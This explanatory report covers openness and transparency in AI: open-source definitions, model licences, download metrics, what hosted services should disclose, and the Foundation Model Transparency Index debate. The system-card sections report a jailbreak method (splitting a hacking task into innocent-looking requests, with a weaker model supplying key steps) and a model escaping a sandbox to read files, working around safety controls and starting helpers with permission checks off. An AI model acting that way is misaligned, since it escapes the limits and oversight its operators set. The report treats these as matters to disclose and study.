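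The "substantially equivalent" test would be hard to enforce. Few people could afford to train a large model to check whether a description was good enough, and a list of web pages becomes less useful as the pages disappear. Publishing the data avoids the first problem and reduces the second. Where the law forbids publication, a detailed description is still far more than most developers provide. The definition may yet change. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of discussions about the definition's future in November 2026.

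### Where the frameworks disagree

The European Open Source AI Index scores openness by degree. It grew out of work by the linguists Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who rated each model as open, partly open or closed on 14 points. These cover what is available, such as data, weights and training code; how well the developer has documented the model; and how people may access it, including the licence. The index separately assesses the base model, which has learned only to continue text, and the version that users talk to. A developer might describe the data for one but not the other.

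Olmo 3 does well under every framework. Its materials match the list for Class I. While the Open Source Initiative was drafting its definition, its reviewers found that the first OLMo met it. The European index rates OLMo far above Meta's Llama models.

GLM-5.3 fails the Open Source AI Definition on data information, training code and licence. It also appears to fall short of Class III, because it has no data card and its licence restricts some companies. On a graded index, it would still get credit for its weights and partial credit for its documentation. The graded score is more useful to the hospital, which mainly wants to run a model on its own machines, but a researcher who needs to know what the model learned from would learn more from its failure to meet the definition.

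The frameworks differ most over models that are open in one respect and closed in another. BLOOM has public data and code but a restrictive licence, and the Initiative's reviewers thought it would probably meet the definition with different legal terms. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse counted the licence as one point of 14 and ranked the related BLOOM-Z near the top of their 2024 table. DeepSeek R1 has a standard permissive licence but fails the definition because its training data is unpublished.

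### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Most prominent releases don't meet even the definition's weaker requirement on data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the required "data recipe".

The result is plausible, but Mozilla presents its method confusingly. Next to the finding, it prints ten points labelled as the Open Source Initiative's definition. These are from the older definition for software and cover matters such as free redistribution and discrimination against fields of work. None mentions training data, so nobody could reach Mozilla's verdict by applying them. The data requirement comes from the separate 2024 AI definition.

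The finding also depends on which models Mozilla analyzed, and it does not show that nobody publishes a data recipe. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. Marcus lists Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that come with their data. Those models were presumably not among the 16, or Mozilla applied a stricter test than its summary suggests. The analysis is best read as evidence about the best-known releases.

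A standard licence also does not establish that a model meets the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. The Initiative makes this point in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), which reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition had a licence the Initiative had approved.

### What licences allow

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change, share and sell what they download, with few conditions beyond keeping the legal notices. Apache 2.0 also grants rights under the contributors' patents. Developers widely use both licences for model weights, although both were written for software and it is not entirely clear how well they fit weights, which are closer to data than to code.

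Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, allow most uses but prohibit a list of others. BLOOM's licence has 13 such restrictions, one of which bars using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. The hospital would have to decide whether summarising a letter that contains test results counts as interpreting them. Anyone who passes on a modified version of the model must pass on the restrictions too. These restrictions conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definitions, which require licences to permit use for any purpose. Supporters of the restrictions accept this conflict because they want legal grounds to object to harmful uses.

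Some companies write their own licences, often aimed at large competitors. Meta's Llama 2 licence required a separate agreement with any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Google and Meta have recently moved to Apache 2.0, while leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive. The MiniMax M3 licence, for example, requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and prohibits certain uses.

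Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used the MIT licence up to GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze, but adds a condition, which Brand and Lambert quote in full. The condition applies if the licensee or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model or anything derived from it for "any commercial purpose".

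The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just what it earns from hosting models. A cloud company above the threshold would need the review even to use GLM-5.3 commercially inside its own business. The licence defines a Model as a Service business as one that gives others access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into particular features and services that only relay requests to another company's host.

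The hospital and the operator of a router that only passed requests along could therefore ignore the condition. Quayside could too, unless a very large company counted as its affiliate. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", although the Chinese text uses a term that is defined in Chinese law. If a very large cloud company owned a third of Quayside, Quayside would need legal advice on whether that company was an affiliate.

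Z.ai also decides the scope and method of the review, though the clause requires it to do so "reasonably". In noze's view, the approval requirement puts the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but most companies can treat it as MIT in practice. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence.

### What a releaser can know about use

A developer can document a model before publishing it, but usually can't report who uses it afterwards or for what, because the weights send no usage data back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a specific misuse to its source. Zhipu staff helped write the framework, so it reflects the experience of a company that releases models.

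Downloads are the easiest thing to count, but they don't measure the number of users. By 2 September 2026, eight days after release, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of the Flash version, according to noze. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a host that downloads it once may serve a million people.

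Quantized copies also complicate download counts. GLM-5.3's page lists 37 quantized versions, whose downloads are counted separately. One set, from the company Unsloth, had 74,544 downloads by 2 September. Totals for a whole model family are even harder to interpret. UC Today reported 942 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen and 476 million for Llama when Qwen overtook it in February 2026. Those figures are decent evidence that developers were turning to Qwen, but weak evidence of how many people used either family.

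Hosts and routers can measure use more directly. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. The data omit everyone who runs a model privately or goes straight to a host. Surveys reach some of those people. In one by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But a survey of developers doesn't cover other people a model affects, such as patients whose letters it summarises.

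A releaser that also runs a service knows about its own customers. It can learn a little more through licence thresholds, which require the largest hosts to seek an agreement or a review. Northfield could reasonably publish its own service's figures, Heron's download counts and the names of hosts that have signed agreements. It could not honestly calculate a total number of users or a breakdown by industry from this information.

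### Openness in practice

A release can contain everything on a framework's list and still be of little use to the people it was meant for. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) distinguishes between the properties of a release, the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope it will have. For example, a licence may permit anyone to modify a model, but most people cannot afford the computing power needed to fine-tune it. Chip prices and export controls, which the developer does not control, can determine who is able to do so.

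GLM-5.3 is about as hard to run as Llama 3.1 405B, since its files alone would need at least ten H100 chips. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and fits on one H100. Retraining it from the published data would still take a large cluster, so many more people can inspect the data than can retrain the model.

Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code, data, documentation and a permissive licence. The dialect's speakers may not realise that "open source" means they can download and change the model. Local institutions may adapt it once and then lack the staff to maintain it. If someone else owns the training data, later versions of the data may not be open. They conclude that an assessment should consider who will use a model and whether those people can keep using it. They don't measure how often such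 failures happen.

In Mozilla's survey, developers' open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% named, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 26%. Mozilla attributes the gap to tooling because larger companies, which can presumably afford the hardware, did no better with open models than smaller companies. Whether the cause is cost or tooling, the remedy lies largely outside the release. Northfield could make Heron easier to install and publish a smaller version, but the hospital would still need machines to run it and someone to maintain them.

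## What a hosted service should disclose

Northfield can document the Heron checkpoint once, but a description of its service goes out of date whenever Northfield edits the system prompt or retrains a filter. The hospital also needs facts that no model file contains, such as how long Northfield keeps the letters.

### What users and patients need to know

Before it signs up, the hospital needs to know whether Northfield's terms ban medical uses, how long the service keeps letters and who can read them. To test the service properly, it needs to know the exact model version, the numerical precision, any system prompt Northfield adds and the kinds of text the filters block. It also needs to know whether another model may answer when a filter flags a letter.

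The service has to provide some of this information with each answer. The hospital could not work out which model summarised a particular letter from a web page listing the possible fallback models. Other information, such as fault reports, needs dates. Suppose staff notice in October that some summaries left out drug doses, and Northfield has reported a fault that affected 2% of requests between 3 and 9 September. The hospital can recheck that week's letters instead of the whole autumn's. If Northfield can also list the affected requests, the hospital needs to recheck only about one in fifty of that week's letters.

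Northfield may also decide that the hospital has broken its rules and close the account. The hospital then needs to know which rule it broke, whether a person or a program made the decision, and how to appeal.

A wrong summary could harm patients, who have not accepted Northfield's terms and do not see labels on API responses. They need to know that a machine summarised their letter, which companies hold a copy and whom to ask for a correction. The hospital would have to tell them most of this, but it can pass on only what Northfield has disclosed.

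### IBM's FactSheets

In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM designed a document for AI services. They based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a company states in writing that its product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the company runs the tests itself.

"FactSheets: Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity" proposes describing the service rather than the model because customers' software interacts only with the service. A speech translation service, for example, may combine separate models to recognise words, translate them and speak the result. Testing each model for safety isn't enough, because safe models can combine into an unsafe service, and it may be possible to build a safe service from unsafe models. Customers also need the facts in a standard form because they are mostly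 software developers, who tend to know less about machine learning than the service's builders.

A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage, meaning the history of its data, models and tests. The lineage should let an auditor find out which version ran at any past moment, how often the supplier had retrained it and why. Every change to the service requires a new FactSheet version. The supplier may add test results to an existing version but may not remove any, so a customer could compare the versions from before and after a problem.

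The proposal also suits companies that host other people's models. Quayside's FactSheet would include Northfield's information about Heron and add what Quayside had done to the model.

Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers, who fill in their own FactSheets, would choose flattering tests, so they wanted standard measures precise enough for customers to reproduce the results. They expected suppliers to publish FactSheets voluntarily because customers would prefer those who did. That may have happened to some extent among business customers, since the three most transparent companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, including IBM, all sell mainly to businesses. But Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most secretive.

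### A system card from September 2026

Large developers now usually publish a system card, which extends the model card to cover the protections around a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, covers both safety training, which changes the model's weights, and product features such as a sandbox, which isolates the model's work from the rest of the computer.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two use the same weights but have different safeguards, as do Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the card is about the model, including how well it writes code, how honest it is and whether it could help someone make a weapon. One paragraph covers the training data, mentioning public web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models.

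The card is more specific about safeguards. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic for hacking and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI classifier. The classifier uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Fable 5.1 is therefore almost exactly as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, and the much higher scores in the card come from Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

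Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the public version. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

Readers have to check which configuration each result comes from. Given a single clearly harmful request, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time in the Claude app with a nearly final system prompt. The system prompt thus prevented about nine-tenths of the failures. Neither test included the filters that Anthropic runs in production. A hospital using the API would write its own system prompt and also get the filters, a combination that neither test covered.

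Anthropic did run one test on the assembled system, its automated audit with all of Fable 5.1's filters and fallbacks on. In this audit, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. Behaviour got slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models behaved worse than Fable 5.1, although they were also less capable of doing harm. The test had about 720 investigations, all with simulated tools, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit of the model, some of which used real tools on isolated computers.

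Anthropic has also begun to publish how much the safeguards reduce performance. As the blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the company listed Fable and Mythos together in a benchmark table for the first time at this launch. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the hacking filters interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

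The card has no section on numerical precision, record-keeping, outages or account closures. The card for Fable 5.2, published in November, has much the same outline, judging by Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The hospital would need to look for the missing subjects on other pages, and it would probably find nothing on precision.

### Published system prompts

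Anthropic publishes dated versions of the core system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that they do not apply to the API. Simon Willison keeps the whole series in a form that makes changes easy to see. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) identifies a long ban on reproducing lyrics as the most striking addition for Fable 5.1. The ban appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

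The prompts are more useful when read with the system card. Anthropic reports there that Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests through the API, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. It also reports that the app's system prompt largely corrected this. The published prompt has a new paragraph that forbids advice on doses but permits warnings about overdoses and dangerous combinations. A developer who uses the API can learn about the weakness from the card and copy the fix from the prompt.

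The published text is incomplete, though. Willison noticed that the new prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet Claude could describe detailed rules for using it. When he asked about this, Claude said the app adds further instructions for memory, web search and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the rules Claude described must have come from somewhere other than the published prompt.

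Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt. In April 2026, a line in that prompt limiting the length of answers made Claude Code worse, and any users who noticed the worse answers could not look up what had changed.

### Change logs and retirement notices

Anthropic's *Release Notes* has separate logs for the API, the apps, the system prompts and Claude Code. The apps' log, also titled *Release notes*, has an entry for 25 August 2026 recording that Claude's memory had become available in Cowork, another Anthropic product. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for team and enterprise plans. A hospital would want to know that default because memory can carry details from one conversation into another.

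A change to a filter can matter as much as a new model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter cut blocked requests by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A biologist who had rejected the service in July would have had good reason to try it again.

System cards also have change logs, but these list edits to the document, not changes to the model. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added a warning that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. Both edits affect how much a reader should trust the results.

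The change log for the Fable 5 card shows that Anthropic removed a footnote when it rewrote its description of the hidden safeguard. Anyone who wants the original wording has to find an older copy or a quotation. Under the FactSheets proposal, the old version would have remained available beside the new one.

A retirement notice should give customers enough time to test a replacement and researchers enough time to finish their experiments. OpenAI's six months' notice for GPT-5 is probably enough for most customers.

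### Data retention

In 2025 Wan and colleagues judged that OpenAI had disclosed enough about how long it keeps data and when it deletes it, and that Anthropic had not. Anthropic's *Covered Models* is now quite detailed about data retention for the Fable and Mythos models. It explains that Anthropic keeps records for at least 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Automated systems check the records for harmful content. Anthropic then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them.

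Customers objected to this rule, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic is introducing a system that lets organisations hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can ask Anthropic to retain no data. The hospital might qualify, but Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement. The hospital would need to hear about a withdrawal before it sent another letter.

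### Usage, enforcement and incidents

Operators disclose much less about how people use their services. Wan and colleagues found that usage and its effects are among the areas companies are most secretive about. An operator can't claim not to know how its model is used, as a releaser can, because every request passes through its machines. A standard form would at least make the gaps easy to see. For the 2025 index, Google, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the index team had to prepare the reports on Anthropic, xAI and four others. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published all of these reports.

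A hosted service should disclose how it enforces its list of banned uses, as well as the list itself. Suppose Northfield closes 4,000 accounts in three months, 300 of their owners appeal, and it reopens 120. Two-fifths of the appeals succeed, which suggests that Northfield makes a fair number of mistakes. But the error rate for all 4,000 closures may be different, because some people with good cases never appeal and people with bad ones may not bother. Northfield could give a better estimate by having staff recheck a random sample of closures and publishing the result.

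A useful incident report gives the part of the service at fault, the dates and the share of requests affected. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of past faults covered causes and dates well but mostly omitted the share. Incidents also include dangerous behaviour by a model. In the September card, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. It also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored internal responses, the model worked around safety controls or started helper programs with permission checks off. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily responses could have almost 10,000 such cases a day, so readers need the volume of traffic as well as the percentage.

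### Operators' reasons for withholding details

Operators reasonably fear that details of a filter will help people get around it. This is a good reason to keep the filter's training examples secret, but a weaker reason to hide that the filter exists. In the first version of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic said it hid a safeguard to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, so it evidently did not consider secrecy essential.

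A visible block helps attackers, who can reword a request and try again. Anthropic accounts for this in its tests by telling an automated attacker each time it is blocked and giving it 400 calls to find a way through. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, although the test did not measure how much the attacker gained from being told. Aggregate figures reveal much less to attackers. For example, Anthropic publishes how much harmful hacking its filter catches and how often it blocks defensive work, but not the test examples.

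Companies also worry that disclosure will help rivals. Arnold and colleagues accepted that the supplier of a service that detects insurance fraud might keep its algorithm secret, but they still wanted the supplier to disclose the general type of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations. Delaying disclosure can also partly address the worry, since an old system prompt or training method loses commercial value as newer models appear. Numerical precision is harder to defend as a trade secret, because a rival would gain little from learning that Northfield runs Heron in 8 bits, while the hospital's results may depend on that precision.

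Privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations but a weak reason to withhold totals. Anthropic measured its filters by having an AI model grade samples of real traffic, using a method meant to protect users' privacy, and published only the rates. Totals for small groups can still reveal what a single customer does. If Northfield had only one hospital customer in Luxembourg, a table of use by country and industry would expose that hospital's activity, so Northfield would have to combine the hospital's figures with those of other customers. Privacy is no reason to conceal how long a service keeps its records.

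If publishing the cause of an incident would expose an unrepaired flaw, the operator can name the affected parts immediately and explain the cause after the repair. It can also show an auditor what it won't publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used a source it could not disclose when it assessed Mythos 5.1 for the September card. METR concluded that the model probably cannot fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but readers can't check the evidence from that source.

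The table below applies these criteria to releases and services. Northfield should make both sets of disclosures because it both publishes and hosts Heron. Quayside should make the service disclosures and refer readers to Northfield's documents for the release disclosures.

| Disclosure | Model release | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, methods and known limits | Yes | Yes, for each model it uses |
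| Test results | For the checkpoint | For the model alone and for the whole service |
| Rules on use | Licence | Terms of service and banned uses |
| Model version | With the files | With each answer |
| Numerical precision | Of the published files | As the service runs the model |
| System prompt | Any that the developer recommends | Full text, with dates |
| Filters and fallbacks | Any supplied with the model | What they cover, error rates, and a label when one acts |
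| Data retention and access | Does not apply | Yes, with exceptions |
| Usage | Download counts, with their limits | Aggregate figures |
| Enforcement and appeals | Any known action over the licence | Procedure, number of closures, appeals and reversals |
| Changes | New checkpoints and corrected documents | Dated log for every part of the service |
| Retirement | End of support; existing copies still work | Advance notice of the shutdown date |
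| Incidents | Flaws found in the model or its files | Part at fault, dates and share of requests affected |

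## The dispute over scoring both with one transparency index

A release and a service call for different disclosures, but people who compare companies often want a single number. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since 2023. In its first edition, BLOOM-Z, whose weights and training data anyone could download, scored only five points higher than GPT-4, whose weights, data and size OpenAI kept secret. Critics objected that one set of questions could not fairly cover both releases and services.

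### How the index works

*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the original paper, describes 100 yes-or-no questions called transparency indicators. Of these, 32 covered the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 covered the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 35 covered its use, including the rules for users and the effects on society. Each yes earned one point, for a total score out of 100, so a topic counted for more if the index team asked more questions about it.

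The team picked ten companies and one flagship model for each, and considered only what the companies had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed 85.2% of the time and settled the remaining disagreements, about 15 per company, by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight contested about nine scores each and gained 1.25 points on average.

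The mean score was 37. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM-Z, is not a company, so the team listed the model under Hugging Face, which had started and led the collaboration.

| Model | Inputs (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Use (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| BLOOM-Z (Hugging Face) | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |

The one-point gap between Llama 2 and BLOOM-Z means very little because the scorers initially disagreed so often. The scores for each group of indicators are more informative than the totals. BLOOM-Z earned three times as many points as GPT-4 on inputs, but GPT-4 closed most of that gap in the other two groups.

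### The critique of October 2023

The four critics, writing for EleutherAI, argued that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. They thought its questions amounted to a list of guarantees a customer might want from a vendor like OpenAI. They wrote that such a list would be very useful to someone choosing a service, but that the team should have described it that way instead of applying it to research releases. Two of the indicators covered whether a developer gives users a reason when it acts against them for breaking its rules, and whether those users can appeal. Both are sensible questions for a company that can close users' accounts, but they did not fit BigScience, which had no accounts.

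The critics counted more than ten indicators that could not apply to BLOOM-Z. Two of these asked for the number of people the model affected and the share of its applications in each market sector. None of the ten companies earned a point for either, so these two indicators lowered BLOOM-Z's percentage but did not change its position relative to GPT-4. They still illustrate the problem, because OpenAI could have collected at least some of this information from its own service, while BigScience could not. The questions about enforcement did affect the comparison. GPT-4 earned four of the five points for usage policy, and BLOOM-Z earned one.

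The critics also complained that the team had not given BLOOM-Z's licence, a RAIL, the credit it would have given a company's terms of service. By their count, BLOOM-Z lost at least seven points as a result. Its published scores are somewhat better than the complaint suggests. All ten developers got the point for stating permitted and prohibited uses, and Bommasani and colleagues mention licence terms as one place they found such rules. BLOOM-Z missed the separate points for permitted users and permitted model behaviour. The critics have a good case on users, since a licence determines who may use a model, but a weaker one on behaviour. A licence can forbid people to use a model for medical advice, but that doesn't show whether the model will refuse to give it.

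The critics calculated that publishing both the weights and the training data earned only 3 points out of 100. The index team had told them that open weights counted towards six indicators, including those for a version-numbering system and a change log. The critics replied that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights. They therefore counted one point for the weights themselves and two for access to the data. GPT-4 also received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although the critics thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. They would have given GPT-4 zero on an index designed for researchers. Bommasani and colleagues partly concede the point about weights and data, writing that the release of such materials "may be significantly underweighted".

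BLOOM-Z also lost points on questions that could apply to a research model. It earned none of the 12 points available for risks and measures to reduce them. The critics argued that writing about possible harm is not transparency, and that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison works for general warnings, but several of the indicators concerned test results. A developer that publishes how often its model produces biased answers tells users something about that particular model.

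The critics rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%, against the published 53%. An earlier version of the post, published by Lambert (2023) as *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, gave a corrected score of 87%. Leaving out inapplicable questions explains only a small part of the increase. Dropping 12 indicators that BLOOM-Z had failed would raise its score to 53 out of 88, or 60%. Most of the rest must come from points that the critics thought BLOOM-Z had earned. For example, the index team had marked BigScience as not disclosing who owned the computers it used, but the critics pointed out that this was in the BLOOM-Z paper, which the model's documentation linked to. The team required developers to state a fact in their documentation or point explicitly to where it could be found, so some of these disputes may be about how explicit a link has to be.

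All four critics acknowledged in their post that they had worked on the BLOOM-Z project or belonged to institutions that took part in it, so they were not neutral judges. They published their scoring sheet, which lets others check the 85% figure line by line.

### The index team's case

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to measure companies. They chose established ones so that they could follow the same organisations for years, and they noted that proposed regulations also focus on companies. On this view, BLOOM-Z was an awkward choice, and its score doesn't show that the index's questions were wrong for OpenAI or Google.

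They included deployment because AI affects society most directly through its use, and because earlier work on AI transparency had mostly focused on data and models. A patient whose letter goes through Heron is probably affected more by how long a host keeps the letter than by which chips Northfield trained on. The team accepted that developers who publish weights may lose the ability to monitor use, but argued that these developers could still be fully transparent by explaining what they do and do not monitor. They also suggested that hosts could pass usage figures back to developers, as Quayside might do for Northfield.

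Under the index's rules, a developer generally earned the point if it stated that it did not do something. In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index team told critics that a developer would earn points for disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for failing to disclaim everything that someone might one day criticise them for.

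The rule is reasonable for a company that knows the questions in advance. One sentence takes little effort to write, and someone who downloads a model may well wonder whether its software reports back to its maker. But BigScience wrote its documentation before the list of questions existed. Bommasani and colleagues accepted only information that was already public on the cut-off date, so BigScience could not have added the missing sentences after seeing its scores. They also describe such statements as exceedingly rare.

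The index team does not appear to have published a separate reply to the post. Its answers are in the correspondence, in the paper and in the changes it later made to the index.

### Fixed and adjusted denominators

Suppose a research project satisfies 60 of the 100 indicators, fails 20 that it could have satisfied, and runs no service, so the other 20 don't apply. Its score is 60% if all 100 indicators count, but 60/80, or 75%, if the scorers leave out the 20 that don't apply.

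The 60% score is the share of the hundred facts that readers can look up. It is useful to a customer or regulator who needs the missing facts, whatever the reason they are missing. Scores calculated this way are also easier to compare, because everyone answers the same questions. The 75% score is better for judging the project's conduct, because it is based only on facts the project could have disclosed.

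Adjusted scores are harder to compare because they may be based on different indicators. A small project to which only 20 indicators apply could score 100% by disclosing 20 facts and rank above a company that disclosed 95 out of 100.

The project could get a third score under the index team's own rule. If it wrote 20 sentences saying that it does not do the things in question, and the scorers accepted them all, it would score 80 out of 100. That is more than the adjusted score. The critics would say the extra points reward paperwork, though readers would at least know that the project's silence did not conceal anything.

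An adjusted score also gives companies a reason to argue that awkward questions do not apply to them. Suppose a company satisfies 50 of 100 indicators and 10 really do not apply, so its adjusted score is 50/90, or 56%. If it persuades the scorers to excuse another 20, its score rises to 50/70, or 71%, without any new disclosure. Northfield might claim that nobody can count Heron's users because anyone can download the model, even though it has exact figures for its own service. A company could also move its hosting into a subsidiary and then claim to run no service.

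The scorers could prevent much of this by deciding in advance which indicators apply to a release and which to a service, and applying both sets to any company that offers both. They should also publish, beside each score, how many indicators they left out. A simpler remedy is to report separate scores for inputs, model and use, as the index team already does, and to put less emphasis on the total.

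### What changed in 2025

The 2024 edition kept the 100 indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, which let them disclose new information. For 2025 the team rewrote most of the list. According to Wan and colleagues, 55 indicators were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and 9 stayed the same. They thank Lambert and two other outside researchers for reviewing the new list.

Several new indicators cover parts of a service that a description of the model would miss. A company now earns points for disclosing the quantization of the model it serves through its main channels, the default system prompt in at least one channel, and its policy on legal action against researchers who test its systems in good faith, including any safe harbours. The team also made some old indicators stricter. A developer used to earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, but now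 has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the developer has published the code and prompts.

The team still divides by 100, but a developer can now earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it. This rule covers a complaint in the EleutherAI post, that people who rent computers may not know how much energy they used, although Wan and colleagues attribute the change partly to conversations with companies. The team again scored only companies, reasoning that nonprofit and academic developers naturally have different practices. This policy excludes the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and its Olmo models. BLOOM-Z was in the first edition only because the team listed it under the company Hugging Face.

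In other respects the index moved further from what the critics wanted. Questions about how often the company enforces its rules and how those rules vary between regions have replaced the ones about reasons and appeals, but they suit a research release no better. Open weights still earn one point, and direct access to the training data now earns one instead of two, though a fully open release could also earn points for its training code and for data that others can recreate. Wan and colleagues now describe the index as "specifically designed to measure the transparency of AI companies", which is close to the description the critics had asked for.

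### The 2025 results

The team scored 13 companies, with a mean of 40.69. IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition.

| Company | Flagship's weights | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | Company | 39 |
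| OpenAI | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 on the index, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. Within the open group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues also give 82.5 and 25.3 for these two averages, but those figures do not match the company scores. The closed companies had the higher median, 37 to 32. The apparent link between open weights and transparency therefore depends heavily on IBM and AI21 Labs.

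DeepSeek and Alibaba earned no points for usage data, model impact or monitoring after release. BigScience could fairly say it had no way to collect usage data, but these two companies could at least report on the customers of their own services.

The critics had also called the index "a mostly pay-to-win game", predicting that companies would hire people to write documents that satisfied the checklist but told readers almost nothing. The results show that effort clearly does raise scores. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the index team compiled. Companies also gained an average of 9.7 points by responding to their initial scores, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

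Part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the weights or a change log, so preparing a report should have little effect on the scores. Companies that wrote their own reports still averaged 4.6 points out of six, while the others averaged 3.5.

IBM's disclosures are also more substantial than the critics feared. Almost all of them copy the format of the team's sample answers, but they include information that competitors keep secret. IBM was the only company to disclose its licensed data sources and the only one to release code for training its model. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, of which $4 million went to data processing. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with both IBM and Google,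 and state that these did not affect the scores.

### Comparing 2025 with earlier years

The mean transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. The conclusion is probably right, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much companies changed. Stanford HAI's summary of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points because the questions had become harder.

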